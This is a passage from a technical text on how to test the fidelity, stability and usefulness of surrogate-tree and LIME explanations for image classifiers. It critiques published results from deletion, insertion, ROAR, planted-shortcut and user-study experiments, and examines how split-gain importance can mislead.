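Errors reported without this baseline are easy to misread. Shrestha and colleagues report a root mean squared error of 0.652 for LIME on a wine dataset, using LIME's default kernel width and a naive Bayes classifier. When the target is a probability, always guessing 0.5 gives an error of at most 0.5, so the linear surrogate did worse than a constant. Its error was 0.009 with a much narrower neighbourhood, but the classifier's output may hardly change over so small a region, and then a constant would also do well.

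$R^2$ can also mislead when the classifier's outputs barely vary. A tree can then reach an $R^2$ of 0.9 by explaining differences of a fraction of a percentage point, so the user should also report the typical error in percentage points.

The weights also affect the score. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, report $R^2$ with and without them. They altered regions of retinal photographs, recorded how an image-segmentation model's detection of features such as blood vessels and lesions changed, and fitted a surrogate made of many small trees. The plain $R^2$ was 0.8503 and the weighted $R^2$ was 0.8465, close enough to show that the choice of weights did not produce the good score. A high weighted score with a low plain one would mean the surrogate is reliable only for images close to the original.

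### Tree-LIME's four cases

In 2019, Shi and colleagues reported early evidence from four cases that trees fit image classifiers better than linear surrogates. One case is a handwritten 7 that a random forest classified with a probability of 1.0. The other three are classes for the photograph of the lamp and couch. Each error below is the gap at the unaltered image, and the times are in seconds.

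| Class | Classifier's probability | Error, linear | Error, tree | Fitting time, linear | Fitting time, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.0 | 0.0529 | 0.0 | 0.0080 | 0.0020 |
| Table lamp | 0.4785 | 0.1479 | 0.0476 | 0.0289 | 0.0060 |
| Studio couch | 0.4203 | 0.2611 | 0.0479 | 0.0150 | 0.0030 |
| Pillow | 0.0227 | 0.0059 | 0.0036 | 0.0120 | 0.0090 |

The tree has the smaller error in all four cases, but the method nearly guarantees this. Tree-LIME deepens the tree until its error is small enough, and Shi and colleagues use the same error to measure fidelity. They did not adjust the linear surrogate in this way. The errors for the lamp and the couch are both just under 0.05, which is what a tolerance of 0.05 would produce.

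Four comparisons are also too few to support a general claim. If the two surrogates were equally good, the tree would still win four out of four independent comparisons about one time in 16, and these are not independent because three use the same photograph. The results show that a tree can match a classifier closely at one point, but not how often it does so or how well the trees predicted the classifier's response to hidden segments.

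The times cover only the fitting, not the queries to the classifier. The largest saving is 0.023 seconds. *Inpainting Insights* measured about 4.4 seconds for a complete LIME explanation, so that saving would be about 0.5% of the total.

### LIMEtree's larger comparison

Sokol and Flach ran a much larger test on three image collections, each with a pretrained network: ImageNet, with photographs resized to 256 by 256 pixels, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 32-by-32 images in 10 and 100 classes. They cut each image into segments with SLIC, filled hidden segments with black and queried every possible mask. They let LIME's linear surrogate use all the segments, which gives it its best possible fit. The table shows the average weighted loss for the network's top class.

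| Images | Network (accuracy) | Number of images | Linear surrogate | Tree at 66% of full depth | Corrected tree at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Inception v3 (77%) | 1,659 | 0.0367 | 0.0060 | 0.0064 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet 56 (94%) | 9,714 | 0.0734 | 0.0217 | 0.0277 |
| CIFAR-100 | RepVGG (77%) | 9,665 | 0.0333 | 0.0059 | 0.0066 |

The typical error falls from 19 to 8 percentage points on ImageNet, from 27 to 15 on CIFAR-10, and from 18 to 8 on CIFAR-100. By construction, complete trees have zero loss on all three datasets.

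Sokol and Flach do not report the loss of a constant prediction, but limits for it can be worked out from their table. A linear surrogate with a baseline term always fits its own masks at least as well as a constant does, so the constant's average loss on ImageNet was at least 0.0367. It was at most 0.25, the largest variance that numbers between 0 and 1 can have. The trees therefore accounted for between 84% and 98% of the variation in the network's outputs on ImageNet, 70% to 91% on CIFAR-10, and 82% to 98% on CIFAR-100. These are good fits, but the linear surrogates could have accounted for anywhere from 0% to 85% of the variation on ImageNet, so the table alone is not enough to determine how poorly they fit.

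The losses for less probable classes show again why the baseline matters. On ImageNet, the linear surrogate's loss was 0.0114 for the second class and 0.0063 for the third. Both are much lower than the loss for the top class, probably because the network's probabilities for these two classes vary less.

The comparison is less even than it looks. Sokol and Flach describe the trees as having two thirds of LIME's complexity, because they divide a tree's depth by the number of segments and assign 100% to a linear model that uses every segment. For an image with eight segments, such as their photograph of the dog and ball, 66% of full depth is a depth of 5. A tree of that depth can have 32 leaves, while the linear surrogate has eight coefficients and a baseline. A surrogate with 32 adjustable values ought to fit 256 masks better than one with nine, but 32 leaves are too many to take in at a glance.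 The depth-2 tree that they drew for readers has four. Their appendix plots the loss against depth for every collection, and those curves are more relevant than the table to someone who plans to show a tree of depth 2 or 3.

They also scored the trees on the same masks used to fit them. This is legitimate with a complete set of masks, but it means the experiment did not test how well a tree predicts images it was not fitted to. The result supports using trees when there are few enough segments to query every mask. It does not apply to a photograph with 50 segments and 1,000 sampled masks, where 66% of full depth would allow more than eight billion leaves.

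The fit also varies widely between images. On ImageNet the trees' loss has a standard deviation of 0.0061, about the same as its mean, so some trees fit much worse than the average suggests. Even with a good average over 1,659 photographs, the fit still needs to be measured on the photograph being explained.

Finally, the table cannot show how much worse a tree fits the top class when it also covers other classes. It lists the top class twice, supposedly once from a tree that covers three classes and once from a tree for that class alone. But the two entries, including their standard deviations, are identical for all three image collections and both tabular datasets. Trees fitted to different targets are unlikely to give exactly the same results, so the figures probably come from the same trees.

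### Testing stability

A tree can predict well and still depend on which masks the program drew. To test this, the user keeps the segments, fill and settings fixed, fits a tree to each of several new samples of masks, and compares the results. If the data include every mask, there is no sampling variation, so only the way the program breaks ties can change the tree.

The root split is the easiest part of the tree to compare across runs. Suppose each run uses 1,000 equally weighted masks, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the strongest segment's true effect is one percentage point larger than the next one's. The weaker segment will still become the root in about three runs out of ten. If the root switches between these two segments, they are nearly tied, and the user should report them as tied.

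Trees with different roots can still make the same predictions, as the reordered dog tree showed. But for the classifier that needs either A or B, a tree that splits only on A and one that splits only on B disagree whenever only one of the two segments is visible. The user should therefore run the same masks through all the trees and compare their predictions as well as their splits.

Leaf values from different runs are comparable only when the paths to the leaves impose the same conditions. A leaf that averages 125 masks with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.018, so its value should typically differ by two or three percentage points between runs. If the value of an important leaf changes by much more than that, the user should draw more masks or remove the lower splits.

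In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) measure the stability of importance scores by the average cosine similarity between the scores from every pair of runs. They say this checks whether the relative order of the features stays the same, but it does so only loosely. If one run gives three segments scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the next gives them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the most important segment has changed, but the cosine similarity is still 0.976. Counting how often each segment ranks first, or in the top three, is more informative.

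Stability is also no evidence of fidelity. A surrogate that ignored the classifier and returned the same scores every time would be perfectly stable. In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's tests on California house prices, the linear surrogate had a stability of 0.999 but an $R^2$ of only 0.297.

### Trees with soft splits

Those tests were meant to evaluate a new surrogate, the neural decision tree. Its splits are soft, so an input can go partly down both branches instead of entirely down one, as in an ordinary tree. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos grow a CART tree and convert it into a small neural network with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. They then adjust all the splits and leaf values together to reduce the weighted squared error, which avoids CART's greedy search.

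They used eight tabular datasets, with a neural network of four hidden layers as the model to explain.

| Dataset | $R^2$, linear | $R^2$, tree | $R^2$, neural tree | Stability, tree | Stability, neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.997 | 0.943 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.961 | 0.816 |
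| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 | 0.983 | 0.931 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.996 | 0.990 |

The neural tree fitted better than the ordinary tree on all eight datasets. The ordinary tree beat the linear surrogate on six, but lost by more than 0.3 on Diabetes and Ames Housing, so a tree is not always more faithful than a linear surrogate. The neural tree was less stable than the ordinary tree on six datasets, most clearly on Digits.

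Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that this variation is not a defect, because it reflects a more expressive model and raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help a user who fitted many neural trees, scored them all on the same fresh samples and kept the best. A user who fits only one cannot tell whether it is among the more faithful ones. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also do not say in the main text whether the scoring samples were separate from the fitting samples. If they were not, the more flexible surrogate had an advantage.

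Bouyahia and Kalogeratos leave images to future work, and soft splits will probably help less with masks. Soft splits are appealing largely because the prediction changes smoothly as a measurement crosses a threshold, whereas a segment is either shown or hidden. Adjusting all the splits together could still improve the fit. But if a mask goes partly down several branches, its prediction mixes several leaf values, and the user can no longer read each leaf as the average output for a definite group of masked images, which is the simplest way to read the tree.

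### What high fidelity leaves unproved

A surrogate can match a model closely without capturing what makes the model accurate. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 against the real costs, but the surrogate scored only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs.

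The size of that gap is puzzling. If both linear models were least-squares fits scored on the same records, the drop from 0.78 to 0.67 would require about 85% of the network's squared error to be a linear function of its inputs. A simple linear correction would then raise the network's own score from 0.87 to about 0.98. Perhaps one of the fits was imperfect, or the fitting and scoring records differed. The distinction does not depend on these numbers, because fidelity is computed without the true answers.

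Eshbaugh trained a network to predict California house prices using homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then compared it with its linear surrogate on that group and on the top 10%. The surrogate predicted prices much less accurately than the network in the middle group, but more accurately in the top group. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reveal that the network had become less reliable for expensive areas.

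These were global linear surrogates for tabular data, but the same reasoning applies to a tree for one photograph, as the wolf detector showed.

A tree with high fidelity can also be badly wrong on a single mask. Suppose a tree over eight segments is exact on 255 of the 256 masks and wrong by 0.9 on the other. Its loss is 0.81 / 256, or about 0.003. If the classifier's outputs have a variance of 0.1, $R^2$ is still 0.97. The bad mask could be the one that hides only the ball, which is the case the user most wants to know about, so the largest errors are worth checking separately.

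### Accepting or rejecting a tree

The user should decide how large an error is acceptable before seeing the tree. A typical error of 10 percentage points may be fine for a claim that hiding the dog's head lowers the probability by 60 points, but it is too large for a claim about a 5-point effect.

1. Query every mask if there are about 11 segments or fewer. Otherwise draw a fitting sample of, say, 1,000 masks and a separate test sample of 500, and remove any test mask that also appears in the fitting sample. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, 500 equally weighted test masks measure the loss to within about 6%.
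2. Calculate the loss of a constant prediction on the test masks. If its square root is already below the acceptable error, the classifier's output hardly depends on the segments, and there is little for a tree to explain.
3. Choose the tree's depth without using the test masks. One way is to fit trees of each depth to four fifths of the fitting sample, score them on the remaining fifth, and repeat until each fifth has served once.
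4. Fit the chosen tree and a linear surrogate to the whole fitting sample. Score both on the test masks, and report the constant's loss, each surrogate's loss and $R^2$, the error at the unaltered image and the largest error in each leaf.
5. Repeat the fit about ten times with new masks, and compare the root splits, the main leaf values, the order of the segments and the predictions on the test masks. If queries are expensive, resample the recorded masks with replacement instead, which approximates the same variation without running the classifier again.

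When the set of masks is complete, the scores in steps 2 and 4 are computed on all the masks, and repeated fits are needed only to check for ties. Deeper trees will then always fit at least as well, so the choice of depth depends on how large a tree the reader can use.

The user should reject the tree if its test $R^2$ is close to zero or negative, or if its typical error exceeds the limit set at the start. If the tree scores much higher on the data used to fit it than on the test data, some of its splits are probably noise, and the user should try a shallower tree before rejecting it. If trees from different runs disagree in their predictions by more than the acceptable error, the user should not present any one of them. If they agree in their predictions but split first on different segments, the user can keep the tree but should not claim that the segment at its root matters most. If the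 overall score is good but one leaf has large errors, the user should not quote that leaf's value, and should query the classifier directly about the images in it.

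## Testing explanations by deletion, known answers and human use

A tree that passes these checks predicts the classifier's outputs well on masked images. Readers usually also want the tree to pick out the segments the classifier relies on, and to help them predict the classifier's answers better. Most of the experiments that follow used LIME's linear surrogate or heat maps, which colour each pixel by its importance. Only one, a small study by Sokol and Flach, tested a surrogate tree.

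### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the deletion and insertion tests used in the earlier comparison on scanned pages. A program removes or restores pixels in order of importance, records the class probability after each step, and computes the area under the resulting curve. A low area is better for deletion and a high one for insertion. In this version, insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph.

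When an explanation uses segments, the program removes or restores all the pixels in a segment together. The invented dog photograph shows how the scores behave if its three segments are the same size and both tests use the same fill.

| Order of segments | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Head, grass, body | 0.30 | 0.57 |
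| Body, head, grass | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Grass, body, head | 0.67 | 0.30 |

Deletion gives the first two orders the same score because, once the head is hidden, hiding either of the other segments lowers the probability to 0.1. Insertion gives them different scores because, once the head is visible, showing the body raises the probability by 0.3, while showing the grass doesn't change it.

Both scores depend only on the order, so a user must turn a tree into a ranking before testing it this way. Two trees with the same ranking get the same scores, even if one has badly wrong leaf values.

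Petsiuk and colleagues used the tests to compare LIME with their own method, RISE, which hides random parts of the image and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that show it. On ImageNet photographs classified by ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME. RISE used 8,000 masked images per photograph and LIME used 1,000, so the extra queries may explain part of RISE's better scores.

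These areas are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues included a ranking that ignores the classifier and removes pixels from the centre of the image outwards. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, it had a deletion area of 0.177, compared with 0.125 for LIME and 0.303 for a ranking by distance from a random point. Assuming that the object is in the middle therefore achieves about 70% of LIME's improvement over the random ranking. On a collection of flower photographs, the centre ranking scored 0.223, almost the same as LIME's 0.218 and better than RISE's 0.244.

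Scores from different papers are not comparable. LIME's insertion score on ImageNet was 0.694 in Petsiuk and colleagues' test but 0.34 in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), which averaged across 100 images. The classifier, the choice of images and the starting picture can all change the score.

### What deletion scores leave in doubt

The main objection, as with the choice of fill, is that the output may fall only because the classifier was not trained on pictures with pieces missing. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a similar problem with insertion, where the classifier may label the picture "balloon" if the first region to appear on a blank canvas is oval. They therefore start insertion from a blurred picture, which has no such sharp edges. For deletion they keep a constant colour, since a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small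 blurred patch from its surroundings.

*Back to the Baseline* (2025) suggests that no current fill avoids the problem. The fills that removed the most information were also the fastest to move images away from the kind the classifier was trained on. The crop-based score in *Inpainting Insights* uses no fills, but it distorts images in another way, by stretching each crop to the classifier's input size whatever its proportions.

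Surrogate trees have a more specific problem of circularity, because the user both fits and grades them by hiding segments. If the data include every mask and the deletion test uses the same fill, the test adds no new information about the classifier. With eight segments, all nine outputs on the deletion curve are already among the 256 recorded ones. The test can still show whether reducing the tree to a ranking lost something. The user can also compute the area under the curve for all 40,320 possible segment orders from the recorded outputs and report how close the tree's order comes to the best. Repeating the deletion with a different fill adds some independent evidence but requires a few new queries.

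The scores also depend on how concentrated the explanation is. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. The paper argues for deletion because its first steps, the part of the curve that matters most for a local explanation, stay close to the original photograph.

For LIME, much of that shape comes from the segments. Hartley and colleagues kept LIME's procedure and changed only the information used to draw about 50 segments. The deletion area was 0.126 with segments based on the image's colours and 0.099 with segments based on the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to each pixel. A fair comparison between a tree and a linear surrogate must therefore use the same segments and fill.

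### Retraining after removal

If the trouble is that the classifier has never seen incomplete pictures, one remedy is to train it on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Produce an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image, the pixels ranked most important, with the average colour.
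3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for several shares, such as 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, training five networks each time.

A steep fall in accuracy counts in favour of the explanation method.

Removing pixels at random gave strong evidence for retraining the network before measuring its accuracy. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With 90% of the pixels removed, its accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining, but networks trained on the damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and most of the drop occurred because the original network had not been trained on such images.

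They also built a small artificial problem with 16 features, only four of which carried information, and ranked the features in the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, which made the worst ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they started removing the useful features.

ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues accept this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy stays high, that is weaker evidence that the pixels were uninformative. For the wolf detector that had learned to look for snow, a correct explanation would mark the snow, and ROAR would remove it. The new network could then learn to recognise the animals themselves, so its accuracy would stay high and the correct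 explanation would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of information has been removed.

ROAR can also give better scores to explanations that contain less information about the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed 90% of each image at random from a collection of bird photographs. The retrained network still reached 62% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 5% when they formed a single rectangle. Neither pattern depended on the classifier. The results differed because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, which makes scattered gaps easy to fill in.

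They then blurred existing heat maps, which cannot add information about the network but makes the removed areas more compact. Averaged over repeated training, one kind of blurring improved the ROAR score in 74 of 81 comparisons and another in 76. They did not test LIME, but its segments are compact by design, so a segment-based explanation may score better than a pixel-based one without describing the network any better.

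Hartley and colleagues tested LIME with deletion and ROAR, using ResNet-50 on photographs of birds and dogs. The table also includes Grad-CAM, a coarse heat map computed from the network's last layers, and guided backpropagation, which traces the class score back to individual pixels. Every number is an area under a curve, and lower is better.

| Ranking | Birds, deletion | Birds, ROAR | Dogs, deletion | Dogs, ROAR |
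|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 0.168 | 0.284 | 0.233 | 0.393 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.099 | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.344 |
| LIME | 0.074 | 0.210 | 0.107 | 0.364 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.046 | 0.231 | 0.080 | 0.435 |

LIME did better than the centre ranking on both tests, although its lead on the dogs was small after retraining. Guided backpropagation clearly had the best deletion scores, but after retraining it did worse than the centre ranking on the dogs. Hartley and colleagues suggest that it is too precise to find everything relevant. Another possible explanation, based on Song and colleagues' result, is that guided backpropagation marks scattered pixels, and a new network can recover much of what they contained from neighbouring pixels.

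ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hartley and colleagues trained 30 networks for each method and left RISE out because its explanations took too long. They measured 4.76 seconds per LIME explanation with ResNet-50. At that speed, explaining ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take one processor about 70 days, before any retraining. Replacing the linear surrogate with a tree would hardly change this, since most of the time goes into querying the classifier. ROAR evaluates the method as a whole, so it could not show whether the tree for one particular photograph is right.

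### Planting a known answer

Deletion and ROAR test explanations indirectly because nobody knows what the classifier uses. Researchers can instead build a problem in which they do know.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The class is the shape, so a network that classifies the pictures well presumably relies on the shape, and a good explanation should mark it. The benchmark is meant to grade heat maps of the same family as Grad-CAM. Many of the shapes are very small, so the benchmark would be hard for a surrogate tree too, because a segment may be much larger than the shape inside it.

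The dataset in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) has a planted shortcut as well as a planted object. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a small photograph, with one of three cues: a coloured patch, a background linked to the class, or a tint over the whole picture. The cue matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the images, depending on the version. With ten classes, a cue assigned at random would match in 10%. One test set keeps the link between cue and class, and another breaks it.

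The second test set is essential because a planted shortcut provides a known answer only if the network has learned to use it. If accuracy is high when the link holds and much lower when it is broken, the network depends on the cue, and an explanation that leaves the cue out is wrong. If accuracy stays the same, an explanation that leaves it out may be right.

Some of the three cues would be much harder than others for a surrogate tree to capture. A patch can fit into one segment. A background usually covers many segments, and hiding one may change very little while the others remain visible. Such a tree cannot express a tint, like the sepia tone mentioned earlier.

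FunnyBirds, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023, removes the need for a fill. Its computer-generated birds have separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, and the program can redraw the same bird with any of them removed. Five removable parts give only 32 versions of a bird, so a user could query the classifier on all of them and compare the outputs with a tree fitted to ordinary occluded pictures. Any difference would come from the fill, the segments or the tree, because the right answers would be known. The classifier would still need to be trained on incomplete birds, or the redrawn pictures would also differ from its training data.

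A researcher can also test explanations on a classifier that is itself readable. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for product reviews with logistic regression and decision trees that used at most ten words per review. LIME's linear surrogate recovered more than 90% of those words on average. The image detector that Garreau and Mardaoui analysed would allow the same test of a surrogate tree, because its formula defines exactly which segments must be bright.

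A method that misses a shortcut planted in a test image is unlikely to find subtler shortcuts elsewhere, so a failure on planted evidence is serious. A success proves less because, as critics of these tests usually object, a method may work on triangles and fail on photographs.

### Why an object box is weaker evidence

Many papers compare explanations with a box or outline that a person drew around the object. In the pointing game, an explanation scores a hit if its most important pixel lies inside the box. RISE scored 87% on the PASCAL VOC photo collection and 51% on the MSCOCO collection, with the same type of network.

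A box records where the object is, not what the classifier uses. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road, an explanation that marks the road is correct but counts as a miss. The pointing game would likewise score a correct explanation of the wolf detector as a miss, and one that wrongly picked out the animal as a hit. Large boxes are also easy to hit by chance, since a random pixel has a 60% chance of landing in a box that covers 60% of the picture.

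As Hartley and colleagues increased the number of segments in their own method, its deletion scores kept improving, but its agreement with the boxes got worse beyond 200 to 300 segments.

The malaria comparison by Schallner and colleagues, described earlier, is somewhat stronger than a typical box test because each cell had only one visible sign of infection. It still assumes that the network used that sign.

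### Randomising the classifier

An explanation can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, starting with the last layers and working backwards, and producing the explanation again. An explanation that hardly changes cannot be describing what the network learned. A second test compares the explanations of a network trained on shuffled labels with those of a properly trained one.

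Guided backpropagation failed the first check, because randomising the network's upper layers left its pictures much the same. Yet it has the best deletion scores in Hartley and colleagues' table, so a good deletion score does not guarantee that an explanation reflects the network's training.

Researchers have run a version of the weight check on LIME's linear surrogate. A surrogate tree should usually pass, because the user fits it only to the classifier's outputs, and random weights change those outputs. Passing is therefore weak evidence in a tree's favor. It confirms that the program is querying the right network, but an explanation that changed arbitrarily with the weights would also pass.

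A failure would be more informative. Blacking out a large, bright segment changes the input a lot, so that segment might appear at the root even if the network has learned nothing. To check, the user can fit trees to 20 networks with different random weights, keeping the segments, fill and masks the same. If each of eight segments were equally likely to be the root, the original root would reappear about two or three times. If it reappears ten times, its size or the fill probably explains part of its importance. The user should also compare leaf values, because a network with random weights may give nearly the same output for every mask, and CART can still grow an elaborate tree from tiny differences.

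### Whether the explanation helps people

An explanation can be faithful to the classifier without helping readers understand it. The most direct test of whether it helps is to show people the explanation and ask them to predict what the classifier will do.

Sokol and Flach tried this with eight participants, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each participant saw an image divided into three segments, with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. The researchers explained the classifier's two most relevant classes for each object, which took six separate explanations with LIME and one tree covering all six classes with LIMEtree. After a short tutorial on reading trees, the participants used both methods in random order, without knowing their names.

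Participants then answered six questions per method, such as whether the presence of the cat raises, lowers or doesn't change the classifier's confidence that there is a dog. Sokol and Flach had asked similar questions before showing any explanation. Those answers had little in common with the later ones, which suggests that people were using the explanations and not just their intuition.

With the tree, participants answered 25% more of the questions correctly. However, all eight rated extracting explanations from the tree by hand as difficult or very difficult, and LIME as easy or very easy to use. Sokol and Flach suspect that people misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident about them. They propose using software to extract the answers from the tree.

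The size of the improvement is uncertain. Eight people answering six questions gives 48 answers per method. If "25% more" means 25 percentage points, the difference is about 2.5 times its standard error. If it means a quarter more correct answers, such as a rise from 50% to 62.5%, the difference is about 1.2 times its standard error, which chance could easily produce. Both figures assume independent answers, but answers from the same person are not independent. Even if they were, a study of this design would need roughly 40 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 62.5%.

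The study also compared one joint tree with six separate linear surrogates, so either the tree structure or the single joint explanation could have helped participants. With three segments, even a complete tree has only eight leaves, so the result does not carry over to a photograph with 20 segments.

The finding that the tree is hard to read is better supported. All eight participants agreed on it, and if they were a random sample of similar users, then likely at least about 69% of such users find the tree hard to read. Most of the participants knew machine learning, so people without that background would probably not find it easier.

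Larger studies have tested heat maps and other kinds of explanation. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues had 1,150 people study a classifier's decisions and then predict its answers to new images. How much the heat maps helped varied widely across the three tasks. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues found that explanations led people to trust even incorrect predictions. A study of surrogate trees should therefore include images that the classifier gets wrong, and should measure how accurately people predict its answers as well as how confident they are.

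### Matching the test to the claim

A user who wants to make a particular claim about a tree can choose the test accordingly.

| Test | Claim that a good result supports | What it cannot establish | Type of explanation in the experiments above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | The ranking puts segments with a large effect on this classifier first, under the stated fill | That the leaf values are right, or that the effect would be the same in natural pictures | Linear LIME and heat maps |
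| Retraining after removal | The method tends to find pixels that are informative for the task | That the original classifier uses them, or that one particular explanation is right | Linear LIME and heat maps |
| Planted evidence | The method can find a cue of this kind when the classifier relies on it | That it will find different or subtler cues in real photographs | Linear LIME (on text) and heat maps |
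| Agreement with an object box | The explanation points to the object | That the classifier uses the object | Linear LIME and heat maps |
| Random weights | The explanation depends on the trained network | That the explanation is correct | Linear LIME and heat maps |
| Prediction by people | Readers like the participants can use the explanation to predict this classifier | That the explanation would help other readers, or with more segments | LIMEtree, linear LIME and heat maps |

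## How importance is computed from a tree and when it misleads

A user who wants to rank segments, whether for a deletion test or a short report, has to reduce the tree to one number per segment. The usual choice is split-gain importance, which software often calls Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity. Every split removes some squared error, and a segment's score is the share of the total removed by splits on that segment:

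$$I(s) = \frac{\sum_{t \,:\, s_t = s} \Delta_t}{\sum_t \Delta_t}, \qquad \Delta_t = \frac{W_1 W_0}{W_1 + W_0}\,(v_1 - v_0)^2$$

Here $t$ runs over the splits in the tree, $s_t$ is the segment that split $t$ uses, and $\Delta_t$ is the reduction in error that CART calculates when choosing split $t$.

The depth-2 dog tree reduces the squared error, originally 0.84, by 0.82. The split on the head removes 0.72, and the two splits on the body remove 0.09 and 0.01.

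| Segment | Error removed | Score | Score if the tie goes to the grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.72 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Body | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

A random tie-break therefore decides whether the grass gets any credit at all.

Shi and colleagues report scores of this kind for the chameleon photograph: 0.7164 for segment 28, 0.0709 for segment 22 and 0.0259 for segment 30. Those three segments lie on the path that leads to 0.991, but the scores are computed over the whole tree. If they add up to 1, as they do in scikit-learn, segments elsewhere in the tree account for the remaining 0.187, nearly twice as much as segments 22 and 30 together.

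Importance scores exaggerate the gaps between segments because the formula squares differences between averages. If three segments independently add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the probability, an exact tree gives them scores of 0.643, 0.286 and 0.071, so the strongest segment scores nine times as high as the weakest although its effect is only three times as large. Segment 28's score of 0.7164 therefore does not mean that it adds 0.7164 to the probability.

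### What the score leaves out

Squaring also removes the sign of a segment's effect. A segment that lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2 gets the same score as one that raises it from 0.2 to 0.8. A reader who sees a segment highlighted as important will probably take it as evidence for the class, even if the segment counts against the class.

A tree for several classes adds the classes' errors together before computing the score. In the earlier "dog" and "sheep" example, the shared depth-1 tree gives the head a score of 1.0, although showing the head raises the average for "dog" and lowers it for "sheep". The grass scores 0, even though it is the better split for "sheep".

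Sokol and Flach acknowledge that LIMEtree's scores can only be positive and do not belong to any single class. In the photograph of the dog and the ball, the ball's segment scores highest, followed by segments 1, 3 and 6, which cover most of the dog. These scores come from a different tree than the depth-2 one that Sokol and Flach drew, which splits only on segments 8, 7 and 3 and would give segments 1 and 6 a score of 0. Each of LIME's three linear explanations shares at least two of its top four segments with LIMEtree's top four. Sokol and Flach find this reassuring, but two random sets of four segments out of eight would also share two on average.

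Because the score is a share, it does not show how much the classifier's output varies. Suppose a classifier returns 0.502 whenever one segment is visible and 0.500 whenever it is hidden. A single split fits these outputs exactly, so the segment scores 1.0, just as it would if the outputs were 1 and 0.

The score also leaves out the variance that the tree fails to explain. In the classifier where ten segments each add 0.09, all ten matter equally, but a depth-3 tree explains only 30% of the variance. If its seven splits fall on seven different segments, the root segment scores 1/3, the two below it 1/6 each, the next four 1/12 each, and the remaining three 0.

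Finally, the score is computed over the whole neighbourhood, so a segment can score above zero without mattering in the original photograph. The exact tree for the dog photograph gives the grass a score of 0.02/0.84, or 0.024, although hiding the grass has no effect as long as the head is visible.

### Equal segments with unequal scores

Three small classifiers, two of them familiar from earlier examples, reveal a more serious problem. Each depends on two segments, A and B, and returns either 0.9 or 0.1:

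- **Either suffices:** 0.9 unless both segments are hidden.
- **Both needed:** 0.9 only if both segments are shown.
- **Exclusive-or:** 0.9 if both are shown or both are hidden.

None of them would change if A and B were swapped, but the tree has to split on one segment first. The table assumes that the tree splits on A first and that all four masks have equal weight.

| | Either suffices | Both needed | Exclusive-or |
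|---|---|---|---|
| Total squared error | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Removed by splitting on A | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Removed by then splitting on B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Score of A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Score of B | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

B scores higher only because it comes second. To see why, let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the segment is shown and −1 when it is hidden. The classifiers can then be written as sums:

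$$\text{either suffices} = 0.7 + 0.2a + 0.2b - 0.2ab$$
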